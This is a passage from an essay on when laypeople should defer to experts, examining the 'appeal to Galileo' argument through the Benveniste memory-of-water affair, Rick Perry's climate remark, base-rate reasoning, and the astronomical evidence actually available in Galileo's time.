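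Grundmann responds to the problem of outrageous claims by arguing that an expert's opinion replaces only those of a layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field. The layperson may still use logic, her knowledge of other subjects, and what she knows of other experts' opinions. She can use simple physics to reject a weather forecaster's prediction that it will rain potatoes, since potatoes grow underground, where the wind is unlikely to pick them up. She can reject the advice to take 4,000 pills an hour because she would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them.

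Grundmann applies this test to eight outrageous claims and finds that laypeople can reject six of them. The other two are the claims about the pills and the pastor, in versions where the listener lives in an isolated community and can't find out what any other doctor or moral expert thinks. He accepts that such a person should believe that she ought to take the pills, or that women are morally inferior, since rational beliefs can be false. This is very hard to accept in the pastor's case, because even in an isolated village, a woman who has lived all her life among other women has much better evidence about their morals than one man's word.

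Keren defends preemption by considering what it means to trust someone. Parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to install hidden cameras. Keren argues that listeners who trust a speaker likewise see a reason not to check her claim against all their other evidence. Jäger objects that trust comes in degrees. A patient can trust her doctor a great deal and still read the leaflet that comes with the pills. Jäger also objects that Keren hasn't shown when complete trust would be rational.

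Grundmann argues more convincingly that a claim can seem obviously false to a layperson and still be true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors, with no car behind it, and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but in studies about 85% of people stay with their first choice because they think the two remaining doors are equally likely to have the car.

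This matters for Lackey's recommendation to follow an authority except when one is certain that he is wrong. Suppose the patient in the earlier example feels certain in 3 of her 42 disagreements with the doctor and overrides him in those. If she is right in 2 of them, her score rises from 90 to 91, and if she is right in only 1, it falls to 89. The policy helps only if she is right more than half the time when she feels certain, and across all 42 disagreements she is right one time in seven.

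### Doing one's own research

"Do your own research" is common advice on the internet, usually from people who distrust official experts. It can mean finding out what the experts think and why, which hardly anyone opposes. The dispute is over whether laypeople should examine the evidence on a technical question and reach their own conclusions.

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compared three ways of dealing with a controversial issue: accepting the experts' conclusions, evaluating the evidence for oneself, and giving up on finding the answer. Teachers of critical thinking recommend evaluating the evidence. Huemer argued that the other two are usually better ways of gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If a layperson's research leads her to the experts' conclusion, her belief is no more accurate than if she had accepted it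 without the research, and if it leads her elsewhere, she has probably made a mistake.

Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch making a similar point. A layperson given the use of an observatory would probably damage the instruments before making any observation. If she did manage one and it contradicted established astronomy, she could rightly assume she had made an error, as students do when their laboratory results come out wrong.

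In *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), Neil Levy agrees that laypeople who investigate expert topics are more likely to lose knowledge than to gain it. But he thinks they can come to understand a subject better, and recommends that they explore it without expecting to confirm or refute the experts. This need not be closed-minded, since students learn physics in much the same way. Ballantyne's distinction between investigating a question and being confident about the answer also applies here. Jäger thinks preemption neglects understanding, because good teachers want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not merely to replace their own reasons with the teacher's opinion.

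Laypeople who investigate a subject may also misjudge how much they have learned. Grundmann cites work by the psychologist David Dunning showing that incompetent people tend not to notice their incompetence, because they can't use the signs competent people use to recognise their own mistakes. A confident layperson will then find many correct expert opinions outrageous.

In *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (2022), Nicholas Light and colleagues reported five studies of American adults on topics including vaccines, genetically modified food and evolution. Participants said how strongly they opposed the scientific consensus, rated their own understanding of the issue, and answered factual questions about science. Those who opposed the consensus most strongly tended to rate their understanding highest and to answer the factual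 questions worst. In one study, participants could bet on scoring above average, and the stronger opponents were more willing to bet and won less money.

These results fit the worry about amateur research, but they don't show that such research caused the opposition. People may reject a consensus for political or religious reasons and only then come to feel well informed. The studies also measured opinions and knowledge, not how much research anyone had done.

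Some laypeople have studied a technical subject and been right to challenge the experts. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) gives the example of ACT UP, a group of American AIDS activists, many of whom had the disease or had friends dying of it. They learned enough about drug trials to argue with researchers about how to run them, and the researchers accepted some of their proposals. The essay adds that a challenge like this probably takes a lot of organisation and hard work, and can succeed only on a very narrow range of questions. The activists also knew things the researchers needed to know, such as which trial rules patients would refuse to follow, so they didn't meet Grundmann's first condition for deferring.

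## The Galileo analogy as an argument

ACT UP's activists could point to proposals of theirs that researchers had accepted. Many people whose claims experts still reject point instead to Galileo, arguing that the learned men of his time rejected him too and he was right. The Galileo analogy is the defence of a rejected claim by comparing its author to Galileo. Scholars call it the appeal to Galileo, and critics call it the Galileo gambit.

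Marianne Doury, a French scholar of argumentation, studied about thirty debates broadcast on French television between 1988 and 1993. They dealt with astrology, parapsychology, homeopathy and similar subjects, which she calls parasciences because their supporters consider them scientific and most scientists don't. She found that the supporters often compared themselves with Galileo. Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"*, summarises her study, adds examples from other disputes and asks when the comparison is a good argument.

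On a programme in June 1988, the astrologer Élisabeth Teissier told an astronomer, Dominique Ballereau, that he reminded her of Lord Kelvin. She said Kelvin had declared that nobody would ever fly because metal is heavier than air. Ballereau answered that the two things were unrelated. She replied, "And Galileo then?"

### From a precedent to a conclusion

Teissier left most of her argument unstated. Doury treats arguments like hers as appeals to precedent, a kind of argument from analogy that uses a past case as a guide to a present one. The past case here is Galileo's trial by the Inquisition, the Catholic Church's court for heresy. The speaker takes Galileo's part and gives the critics the part of the Inquisition. Written out, the argument runs:

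1. The authorities of Galileo's time rejected his claim and punished him for defending it.
2. He was right.
3. My claim is like his, and my critics are like those authorities.
4. So people should accept my claim, or at least not dismiss it yet.

Doury calls the argument's conclusion strong if listeners are meant to accept the claim, and moderate if they are meant only to suspend judgement until later research settles the matter. A speaker who shifts between the two can defend the moderate conclusion when challenged and still leave the audience believing the strong one.

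Hardly anyone in a television studio disputes the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third. Doury's debaters supported it by calling their critics enemies of progress or saying they had religious, emotional or financial motives. They also accused them of arrogance and cruelty toward the weak. Some debaters presented themselves as people who had mastered orthodox science and then abandoned it out of a higher loyalty to the truth. Doury notes the irony of casting scientists as the Inquisition in the name of a founder of modern science.

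Finocchiaro found the same argument in a creationist book, whose authors accuse biologists of refusing to look through the telescope. He also found it in the Galileo Movement, an Australian group opposed to the consensus on climate change. Defenders of a consensus use Galileo as well. In 2014 the journalist Jeffrey Kluger wrote in *Time* that people who deny evolution or climate change would have Galileo rolling over in his grave.

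Scientists also cite Galileo for reasons unrelated to his trial. In a 1953 foreword to Galileo's *Dialogue*, Albert Einstein compared an assumption he rejected in physics with the ancient belief that the universe has a centre that makes heavy things fall. Both assumptions, he wrote, introduce something that acts on matter although matter can't act on it. Readers can examine the reason Einstein took from Galileo, whereas Teissier cited only a similarity to Galileo's position.

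### The memory of water

The most instructive use of the analogy in these years came from Jacques Benveniste, a respected scientist who directed an allergy laboratory near Paris for INSERM, the French national institute for medical research. *L'affaire de la mémoire de l'eau* (Kaufmann, 1993) reports that he had already published in *Nature* in 1972, 1977 and 1979. In the early 1980s he allowed a young homeopathic doctor to test very dilute substances in the laboratory, under a contract with a homeopathic manufacturer. Homeopaths treat an illness with small doses of a substance that would cause similar symptoms in a healthy person, and they often dilute it until none should be left.

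The experiments used basophils, white blood cells that take part in allergic reactions. Basophils carry an antibody called IgE on their surface. When an allergen attaches to the IgE, the cells release histamine from granules inside them. A dye colours the granules, so a researcher with a microscope can count how many cells have lost theirs. In place of an allergen, Benveniste's team used a goat antibody that attaches to human IgE. They diluted it tenfold, then diluted a sample of the result tenfold, and so on for 60 and sometimes 120 steps, shaking the liquid hard each time.

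Finocchiaro shows why the results were so hard to believe. Suppose the first sample holds 10²⁴ molecules of the antibody. Each dilution leaves a tenth of them, so after 24 dilutions about one remains. After 60, the chance that even one remains is about 1 in 10³⁶. Yet *Human basophil degranulation triggered by very dilute antiserum against IgE* (1988) reported that the effect came and went in waves up to the highest dilutions, with 40 to 60% of the basophils losing their granules at the peaks. Its thirteen authors, including Benveniste and his colleague Elisabeth Davenas, suggested that the organisation of the water molecules might carry the information. Benveniste told *Le Monde* that it was like shaking a car key in the Seine in Paris, then starting the car with a few drops of water collected at Le Havre. He also compared the change in thinking to the move from a flat Earth to a round one.

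Benveniste submitted the paper in June 1986, and Kaufmann describes about eighteen months of hard and sometimes tense negotiation over it. The referees found little wrong with the substance but thought the results incredible and suspected some error in the handling. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, asked for repetitions by other laboratories, and groups in Israel, Italy and Canada reported the same effect. The repetitions were not fully independent, since Davenas went to Israel to work on the ones there. Maddox published the paper on 30 June 1988, with a printed reservation and an editorial advising readers to suspend judgement. He also required Benveniste to admit a team of investigators after publication, although he had declined Benveniste's several offers to receive such a visit beforehand.

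Maddox came in July with James Randi, a magician known for exposing psychics, and Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific fraud. They first watched the laboratory obtain its usual results. Then they blinded the experiment by coding the tubes, so that the people diluting and counting didn't know which tube held what. Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory* reports that they wrapped the codes in foil, sealed them in an envelope and stuck it to the ceiling. The effect disappeared. *Is there antibody there?* (Kay, 1988), a clinical immunologist's account, reports that all three properly blinded runs were negative.

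The investigators concluded that the researchers had made no serious attempt to rule out systematic error, including bias in observers who knew what result to expect, and that the laboratory had "fostered and then cherished a delusion". They did not allege fraud. They were also dismayed that a homeopathic company paid the salaries of two of Benveniste's colleagues, though they admitted that the company had paid their hotel bill. Benveniste compared the visit to the Salem witch hunts. He said that everyone on his side might be wrong in good faith, but that "only the future knows".

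Later research went mostly against Benveniste. Hirst and colleagues (1993), in *Human Basophil Degranulation Is Not Triggered by Very Dilute Antiserum against Human IgE*, could not reproduce the effect. A 2004 report from several laboratories, *Histamine dilutions modulate basophil activation*, described an effect of extremely dilute histamine under blinded conditions. But Ball, in *Philip Ball would rather forget the memory of water*, writes that attempts to repeat Benveniste's own experiment never gave unambiguous results.

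The strongest evidence comes from Francis Beauvais, one of the thirteen authors. *Memory of water and blinding* (Beauvais, 2008) describes demonstrations on isolated hearts that Benveniste later staged to convince other scientists. When the team knew which samples were active, those samples had an effect and the plain water didn't. When an outsider had coded the samples, the effects were just as clear but occurred at random, so plain water sometimes seemed to work too. Beauvais concluded that the results reflected the experimenters' expectations more than anything in the samples. He had good reason to defend the work, so his testimony is much stronger evidence than the same statement from Randi would be.

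Maddox published a paper that his referees didn't believe and investigated it only afterwards. Doury argues that he did so because he was afraid of looking like one of Galileo's inquisitors. In October 1988, when he closed the discussion in *Nature*, Maddox wrote that he should have been more cautious. Benveniste had telephoned after what Maddox's colleagues had hoped was the final rejection, to protest that *Nature* was about to suppress one of the greatest discoveries of the century. Maddox could not remember whether Benveniste had compared himself with Galileo in that call or during the later visit to Paris.

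This supports Doury only in part. Maddox plainly regretted giving way to a complaint about suppression, but if he first heard the Galileo comparison in Paris, he had already published by then. His editorial also gave other reasons for publishing, including that rumours about the work were already circulating in the French press and that alert readers might find the flaw. Still, the accusation that he was suppressing a discovery seems to have had an effect that the data alone did not. Benveniste never accepted defeat. According to an obituary that Improbable Research's *Remembering Jacques (2 Igs) Benveniste* (2011) reprints in part, he compared himself with Galileo towards the end of his life and said he was in the running for a Nobel Prize.

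### Whether the cases are alike

The natural reply to any analogy is that the two cases differ. The French critic Norbert Bensaïd, quoted by Doury, wrote that Galileo based his claim on observation and reason, and that his opponents rejected it in the name of revealed religion. Today, he argued, supporters of the parasciences usually offer revelations, and scientists reject them with reasons.

Finocchiaro thinks this is the proper way to criticise the argument, provided the critic gets the history right. Bensaïd's version is too simple, because Galileo had two kinds of opponents. Some were Church officials who had power over him but knew little astronomy. Others were astronomers and philosophers whose own work led them to think that the Earth stands still. Finocchiaro considers it wrong for officials to silence a scientist but proper, and even necessary, for other scientists to criticise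 him, a distinction that people miss when they call every critic an inquisitor.

Finocchiaro also distinguishes reasoned denial from empty denial. Galileo rejected the accepted astronomy, worked out an alternative, and argued for it in detail. Someone who only says that the experts may be wrong has done nothing comparable, so Finocchiaro would not let them compare themselves to Galileo.

Benveniste does well on this second point, since he had done years of experiments and published them, but he fails on the first. One of his defenders, the physicist Giuliano Preparata, urged scientists to go and examine Benveniste's test tubes rather than repeat the error of those who refused to look through Galileo's telescope. Finocchiaro remarks that Maddox and his team did go and examine them. They also printed Benveniste's paper before the visit and his reply after it.

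*Nature*'s editors and investigators treated Benveniste rudely. Randi performed magic tricks during a crucial test, and Kay thought that *Nature* had no right to publish a paper its editors clearly believed to be untrue, because this created a sensation at Benveniste's expense. Benveniste had reason to be angry about that. But investigators can be rude and still run a good blinded test, and when a journal stops printing letters on a subject after four months, the author can still publish elsewhere.

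### Unpopularity as a reason

Other critics say the argument treats rejection as a sign of truth. Alain Cuniot, replying to Teissier in a book, wrote that "if Galileo was right, that was not because he was unappreciated". He added that people can fail to convince scientists because they are temporarily misunderstood or simply because they are wrong.

Doury connects this charge with a well-known error in logic. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, described scientific revolutions in which most of the profession at first resists the new theory. Suppose a defender of astrology reasons that scientists would reject astrology if it were the start of such a revolution, and that they do reject it, so a revolution is coming. This is like arguing that a man must have shingles because people with shingles have a rash and he has a rash, when many other things cause rashes. Scientists reject theories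 for many reasons too, most often because the theory is false.

Finocchiaro doubts that many people argue this way. He writes that nobody in his right mind would take near-universal rejection as a decisive reason to believe something, and that "not even astrologers and creationists are that stupid". In the usual argument, unpopularity is one of several similarities between the speaker and Galileo, so objecting that unpopularity proves nothing amounts to objecting that the analogy is weak. He is also reluctant to add a new fallacy to the textbooks. To call the argument a fallacy, a critic would have to show that it is a common type of argument that seems correct but isn't. But its quality varies with how much the speaker's case has in common with Galileo's.

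Finocchiaro is right about Preparata, who asked only for an inspection and gave a reason for it. He is more generous than he needs to be to people who, like Teissier, mention Galileo and stop there. If rejection is the only likeness a speaker offers, the whole argument rests on it, whatever the speaker would say on reflection. Finocchiaro calls the analogy very weak in that case. Whether to call it a fallacy matters little, since it easily meets the looser definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. Either way, the listener should ask what else the speaker has in common with Galileo.

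### The rejected claims that nobody remembers

Critics can also answer one precedent with another. Scientists at first gave some credit to N-rays, a supposed new form of radiation, and to cold fusion, which supposedly produced nuclear energy in a tabletop apparatus, but both claims failed. Doury thinks a weakness of this reply is that no failed discovery is nearly as famous as Galileo. Finocchiaro answers that fame is irrelevant. The listener has to decide which past case the present one resembles more, and it is much easier to resemble an ordinary failure than Galileo.

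A 2014 post on arguing by analogy at RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, observes that people who trust climate science compare its critics to flat-earthers, while people who distrust it compare those critics to Galileo, and that each comparison shows only what the speaker already thought. The post suggests starting instead from how often each kind of case occurs. Scientists have rarely had to give up a broad consensus, so a sensible person presumes that a consensus is right unless there is very strong evidence against it.

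Suppose, for example, that experts have rejected 1,000 claims, and 10 of them are right. Suppose also that experts ridicule 80% of the claims they reject, whether right or wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridiculed | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Not ridiculed | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| All rejected claims | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 ridiculed claims, 8 are right. That is 1%, the same share as among all the claims. Like the praise of the dealer who calls every car sound, the ridicule has a likelihood ratio of 1 (80% divided by 80%), so it is not evidence either way.

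Nobody knows the true base rate, and it surely varies between fields and with how firmly the experts reject a claim. A defender of the analogy might say that 100 of the 1,000 claims are right, not 10. Then a ridiculed claim has a 10% chance of being right, but so does a claim that experts rejected politely. Whatever the base rate, ridicule doesn't change the chance that a claim is right, as long as right and wrong claims are equally likely to be ridiculed.

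Ridicule is evidence about a claim only if experts ridicule right and wrong claims at different rates. If they ridiculed 90% of the right claims and 45% of the wrong ones, ridicule would double the odds that a claim was right, raising a probability of 1% to about 2%. This might happen when the critics know the truth and want to hide it. A company might calmly refute false complaints about its product and mock the true ones because it has no answer to them. Among scientists the opposite seems likelier, since claims with obvious mistakes are easier to laugh at. If scientists ridiculed 80% of the wrong claims and only 40% of the right ones, ridicule would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.5%. Anyone who cites ridicule as evidence for his claim therefore has to show that his critics ridicule right claims more often than wrong ones.

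Selective memory makes the base rate look much higher than it is. Suppose the public remembers all 10 of the rejected claims that proved right, because they make good stories, but only 5 of the 990 that proved wrong. Two thirds of the remembered claims will then have been right, compared with only 1% of all the rejected claims. Galileo is famous partly because he was right, so his fame can't show how often people in his position are right.

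Evidence can separate the 10 right claims from the 990 wrong ones if a right claim is much more likely to produce it. If 80% of the right claims and 2% of the wrong ones would pass a blinded experiment, about 8 right claims and 20 wrong ones will pass, so a claim that passes has a 29% chance of being right. Passing a second, independent experiment of the same kind raises that chance to 94%. A claim that fails the first experiment has about a 0.2% chance of being right. Benveniste's claim failed a test of this sort in July 1988, and a comparison with Galileo could do little to support it after that.

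### What the precedent does support

Galileo's case shows that nearly all the recognised authorities on a question can be wrong together, and this one example is enough to refute the claim that whatever experts agree on must be true. RealClimate's post accepts analogies of this kind, which give a counterexample to a general rule. But Galileo's case doesn't refute the defeasible argument from consensus, because that argument allows that experts can be wrong.

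The case also supports a rule against punishing dissenters. The Inquisition would have been wrong to punish Galileo even if the Earth had turned out to stand still, so the rule protects people whether or not they are right. The rule also helps outsiders, since a consensus is weaker evidence when experts risk their jobs by disagreeing.

In 2010, French climate scientists wrote an open letter, eventually signed by about 500 of them, asking the research minister and the heads of scientific institutions to protect their field against accusations by two prominent critics, Claude Allègre and Vincent Courtillot. Benoît Rittaud publicly objected that political authorities have no business settling a scientific dispute, and that a scientist who felt slandered could go to court. A blogger, Laurent Berthod, joked that Galileo was now appealing to the Inquisition against his bad colleagues. This was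 a fair complaint about whom the scientists had asked for help, but it gave no reason to think that Allègre and Courtillot were right about the climate.

The moderate conclusion, that people should not dismiss a claim yet, is sometimes reasonable even when the claim is probably false. Suppose a test costs 10,000 euros and the discovery, if real, would be worth 10 million. Even a 1% chance that it is real is then worth 100,000 euros, so somebody should run the test. This reasoning depends on the price of the test and the value of the discovery, and does not need the Galileo analogy. Once a claim has failed a good test, its supporters need new evidence to justify another. Saying "only the future knows" does not help them, because it is equally true of every claim among the thousand.

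### Rick Perry's answer

Shortly before the Republican presidential primary debate of 7 September 2011, one of the candidates, Governor Rick Perry of Texas, said that scientists were coming forward almost daily to question whether humans are changing the climate. As Sekula quotes the exchange on his blog, the debate's moderator asked Perry which scientists he had found most credible. Perry replied that the science was not settled and that it was nonsense to jeopardize the economy over it. He added that a group of scientists had stood up and said "here is the fact", but "Galileo got outvoted for a spell."

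*Mother Jones* (2011) pointed out that Perry had not named a single scientist, and a *Los Angeles Times* editorial, *Rick Perry* (2011), called his answer the "intellectual nadir of the debate". The historian Bruce Hunt was more cautious, writing in *At the Debates* that it is hard to say exactly what Perry meant.

The most charitable reading of Perry's answer is the moderate one, because he ended by telling people to find out what the science truly is before they risked the economy. Even on that reading, his argument is weak. He offered no alternative explanation of the warming, so by Finocchiaro's distinction his answer was an empty denial. Some other opponents of the consensus do offer reasons, and Finocchiaro allows them the comparison with Galileo. The only similarity Perry mentioned was being outvoted, and nobody was trying to silence him. He governed a large state and was speaking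 on national television.

Rejection by experts is evidence against a claim if the experts reject wrong claims more often than right ones. Suppose they reject 95% of wrong claims and 20% of right ones. A claim that began with an even chance of being right then falls to about 17% when they reject it. Perry cited the rejection as if it were neutral or even slightly favourable evidence. Suspending judgement also doesn't settle what to do in the meantime, as he assumed it did, because waiting does harm too if the scientists are right.

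Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against the scientific consensus on climate change, replied that Perry's comparison was "exactly backwards", since modern scientists follow the evidence as Galileo did and their opponents resemble his critics in the Church. Its comparison is probably more accurate than Perry's, but only measurements, not analogies, can show whether humans are warming the planet.

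The moderator had asked a good question. If Perry had named a scientist, listeners could have checked whether that person worked on the climate, what he had said and what evidence he had. They could not do this with Galileo, who died in 1642 and had expressed no opinion on human-caused climate change.

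## What the evidence was in Galileo's own case

Galileo was right that the Earth circles the Sun, but the best observations of his lifetime did not settle the question, and some of them seemed to count against him. People who compare themselves to him usually assume that he had proved the Earth moves and that the experts refused to see it.

### Three systems, not two

The ancient astronomer Ptolemy put a motionless Earth at the centre, with the Moon, Sun, planets and stars circling it. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus, a cathedral canon who did astronomy on the side, published a system in which the Earth turns once a day and circles the Sun once a year. Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman with the best observatory in Europe, later proposed a third system, in which the planets circle the Sun, while the Sun, Moon and stars circle a motionless Earth.

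Tycho's system had a great advantage. It gave the same distances and directions between the Earth, Sun, Moon and planets as Copernicus's, because it was the same model with the Earth held still instead of the Sun. Astronomers therefore couldn't tell the two systems apart by watching only those bodies. They had to look at the stars or find some effect of the Earth's motion on the Earth itself.

| | Ptolemy | Copernicus | Tycho |
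|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of Venus | Never more than a crescent | Crescent to full | Crescent to full |
| Yearly shift in the stars | None | Some | None |
| Sideways drift of falling objects | None | Slight | None |

Galileo tested Ptolemy's system with his telescope. In March 1610 he announced that four moons circle Jupiter, so not everything in the heavens circles the Earth. He then watched Venus go through phases like the Moon's. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so its lit side mostly faces away from us. But Galileo saw it nearly full, which can happen only when it is on the far side of the Sun.

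The leading astronomers checked Galileo's observations themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005), Christoph Clavius and his fellow Jesuits at the Collegio Romano in Rome confirmed his 1610 discoveries and gave a banquet for him when he visited in 1611.

These discoveries ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho's. Georg Locher's 1614 book against Copernicus included diagrams of Venus circling the Sun and of Jupiter with its moons. Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) compared Copernicus's system only with Ptolemy's, although Tycho's was the rival that most needed an answer.

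### The size of the stars

If the Earth circles the Sun, an astronomer sees the stars from opposite sides of its orbit in January and July. The stars should seem to shift a little, as a lamp post seems to shift against the houses behind it when a person crosses the street. Astronomers call this shift annual parallax, and nobody then could detect it. Copernicus answered that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. He was right, but he had no independent evidence for it.

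Christopher Graney, an American physics teacher turned historian who now works at the Vatican Observatory, has done the most to revive the argument that Tycho drew from this. *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (Graney 2011) gives the figures. The Sun looks about 31 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) wide, and Tycho measured a typical bright star at 2 arcminutes. He could fix a star's position to within about 1 arcminute, so any parallax he failed to detect had to be smaller than that.

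A star's parallax equals the width the Earth's orbit would appear to have from that star. The orbit would therefore look at most 1 arcminute wide from a bright star, while the star looks 2 arcminutes wide from the Earth. Since the distance is the same in both directions, the star must be at least twice as wide as the Earth's orbit.

In Tycho's system, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, about 12.5 times as far away as the Sun, while in Copernicus's they had to be at least 6,875 times as far away as the Sun. The table shows how wide the stars would be at these distances, compared with the Sun.

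| Star | Width measured by Tycho | True width in Tycho's system | True width in Copernicus's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright (first magnitude) | 120 arcseconds | 0.8 Suns | 440 Suns |
| Middling (third magnitude) | 65 arcseconds | 0.4 Suns | 240 Suns |
| Barely visible (sixth magnitude) | 20 arcseconds | 0.13 Suns | 74 Suns |

(An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.) Tycho's objection to a moving Earth rested on measurements. He thought the last column absurd because it made the Sun tiny compared with the stars. The German Copernican Christoph Rothmann replied by appealing to God, arguing that no star was too big for an infinite God to make and that a greater king deserves a larger palace.

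Copernicans could also reply that Tycho's stars had to circle the Earth every day. At the distance he gave them, about 14,000 times the Earth's radius, they would travel roughly one Earth radius every second. According to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), the German astronomer Johannes Kepler answered Tycho by looking for proportion in speeds instead of sizes. In Copernicus's system, the planets move more slowly the farther they are from the Sun, and the stars, which are farthest, don't move. An astronomer around 1600 had to accept either enormous stars or enormous speeds, and it isn't obvious which was worse.

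The telescope did not end the argument. It showed stars as much smaller than Tycho had thought, but still as round discs. The discs are an illusion caused by light spreading out as it passes through a small opening, which George Airy first fully explained in 1835. Galileo took the discs for the bodies of the stars, and said in the *Dialogue* that the brightest are at most 5 arcseconds wide. He reasoned that a faint star the same size as the Sun must be 2,160 times as far away, which would make its parallax too small to notice. Graney (2010), in *Riccioli Measures the Stars*, points out that the parallax would be noticeable. At that distance the star would shift by about 3 arcminutes, which Tycho could have measured without a telescope.

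### Riccioli's weighing of the arguments

Giovanni Battista Riccioli, an Italian Jesuit astronomer, published the fullest review of the dispute in 1651, nine years after Galileo's death. He measured the disc of Sirius as 18 arcseconds wide and assumed he would have noticed a parallax of 10 arcseconds. On those figures, Sirius would be 1.8 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Both numbers are much smaller than Tycho's, but their ratio is nearly the same.

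*126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) summarises the whole of Riccioli's review, which has 49 arguments for Copernicus and 77 against. Riccioli judged the arguments on their merits, although older historians often ridiculed him for deciding the matter by counting. He thought that most of the arguments on both sides had good answers, and he rejected some on each side as ignorant or silly. He relied mainly on two that he thought Copernicans couldn't answer, one of which was based on the size of the stars.

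The other concerned falling and flying objects. Galileo had argued that people can't feel the Earth move because they share its motion, as someone below deck on a smoothly sailing ship can't tell that it is moving. This is right for a ship going straight ahead, but the Earth also turns. The top of a tower travels in a slightly larger circle than its foot, so it moves slightly faster. A ball dropped from the top should land a little to the east. Likewise, a cannonball fired north should drift east. Riccioli believed that good gunners could put a shot into the mouth of an enemy's cannon, and so would surely have noticed any drift.

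His reasoning was sound, but the effect is tiny. A ball dropped from a 100-metre tower in Bologna, where Riccioli did his experiments, would land only about 1.5 centimetres to the east. Isaac Newton proposed the same test to Robert Hooke in 1679, and Hooke tried it without success.

Riccioli's verdict is weaker evidence than his measurements. By 1651 the Church had forbidden Catholics to defend Copernicus, so a Jesuit would have had to reject his theory whatever the evidence. The historian J. L. Heilbron, whom Graney quotes, thinks Riccioli's opposition ultimately rested on faith. But anyone with a good telescope could repeat the measurements. Tycho had also reached the same conclusion, and as a Lutheran who died in 1601, he had no reason to please Rome.

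Other historians think Graney goes too far. Finocchiaro (2017), in *Reply to Chris Graney, Letter to the Editor*, agrees that it is a myth that only dogma held Copernicus's theory back. But he accuses Graney of creating the opposite myth in his book on Riccioli, *Setting Aside All Authority* (2015), that the scientific arguments clearly favoured a motionless Earth until the later seventeenth century. In his earlier article on appeals to Galileo, Finocchiaro holds that the *Dialogue* showed the arguments for the Earth's motion to be much stronger than those against it, but that the question was not yet settled.

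The two historians therefore agree that nobody had proved the Earth's motion by 1632, but disagree about which side had the stronger case. Finocchiaro seems right that "clearly" is too strong, because Tycho's system required the stars to circle the Earth at great speed and had no better physics to explain their motion. Graney's work still shows that a competent astronomer could reject Copernicus for scientific reasons.

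### Galileo's argument from the tides

Galileo wanted to prove that the Earth moves, and he thought the tides did so. Blåsjö (2021), in *Galileo, Ignoramus*, notes that he listed them among his three best arguments for the Earth's motion. He compared the sea to water in a basin, which stays level if the basin sits still or moves steadily but surges back and forth if the basin speeds up and slows down. The Earth's rotation and its motion around the Sun add together on the side facing away from the Sun and partly cancel on the side facing it, so each sea moves fastest at midnight and slowest at noon. Galileo believed that this change of speed makes the water surge.

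The theory predicts one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. Galileo attributed the Mediterranean's two tides to the sea's length and depth, which he said made the water rock back and forth more often. In 1616 he wrote that Lisbon, on the much wider Atlantic, had one high tide a day. This was false, and he had learned of the mistake by 1619.

Galileo kept the theory in the *Dialogue* but left out Lisbon. Several historians take this as a sign that he clung to his idea despite the evidence. Graney (2024), in *Galileo and Buonamici on the Tides of the Sea*, partly defends him. In 1630 a correspondent in Madrid, Giovanfrancesco Buonamici, told Galileo of a Spanish book on navigation that correctly reported places in the East Indies with one tide a day. Graney thinks Galileo probably meant to use this report and forgot. Without it, he had no answer when Zaccaria Pasqualigo, one of three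 men the pope appointed to examine the *Dialogue*, objected that high and low tides come six hours apart, not twelve.

The argument would have failed even with the East Indies. High tide comes about 50 minutes later each day, in step with the Moon, but the cause Galileo proposed would produce it at the same hour every day. Kepler had correctly attributed the tides to the Moon, but Galileo, himself an expert, dismissed the idea and wrote that he was astonished to find so able a man believing such "puerilities".

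### Astronomers, philosophers and officials

Tycho, Locher and Riccioli opposed the Earth's motion as astronomers, and so did Simon Marius, a German who argued in 1614 that the discs of the stars supported Tycho. Many philosophers objected instead because they followed Aristotle, who had taught that heavy things naturally come to rest at the centre of the universe. Some also cited the Bible, as Lodovico delle Colombe did in 1611. In 1613 Cosimo Boscaglia, a professor at Pisa, suggested that Galileo's view might be heresy, though only Church officials could forbid anyone to hold it.

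Some people belonged to more than one group. Francesco Ingoli, a well-connected clergyman, debated with Galileo in Rome and sent him a written list of objections in January 1616. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (Graney, 2012) translates the list. Most of the objections are mathematical or physical, and many come from Tycho. Ingoli asked Galileo to answer the weightier mathematical and physical objections, but didn't ask for a reply to the theological ones. His one original argument was a blunder. He claimed that if the Sun were at the centre of the universe, it would show more parallax than the Moon, but parallax depends on an object's distance from the observer.

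In 1615, Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian of the Inquisition, wrote that if someone found solid proof of the Earth's motion, the Church would have to reinterpret the passages of Scripture that seem to deny it. Until then, he wrote, the Church should read them literally.

### What the Church decided in 1616 and 1633

On 24 February 1616, eleven theologians whom the Inquisition had consulted gave their opinion on two statements. They called the first, that the Sun stands still at the centre of the world, "foolish and absurd in philosophy; and formally heretical". They judged the second, that the Earth moves, equally bad in philosophy and "at least" erroneous in faith. ("Philosophy" then included physics and astronomy.)

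The semicolon in the theologians' statement separates two verdicts, one on the science and one on the faith. Graney (2014), in *The Inquisition's Semicolon*, reproduces the original document and shows that many later editions replaced the semicolon with a comma or left it out, which can make the theologians seem to say that the idea was absurd because it contradicted the Bible. Graney thinks they probably relied on Ingoli's essay, and therefore on Tycho, which would make the condemnation partly scientific.

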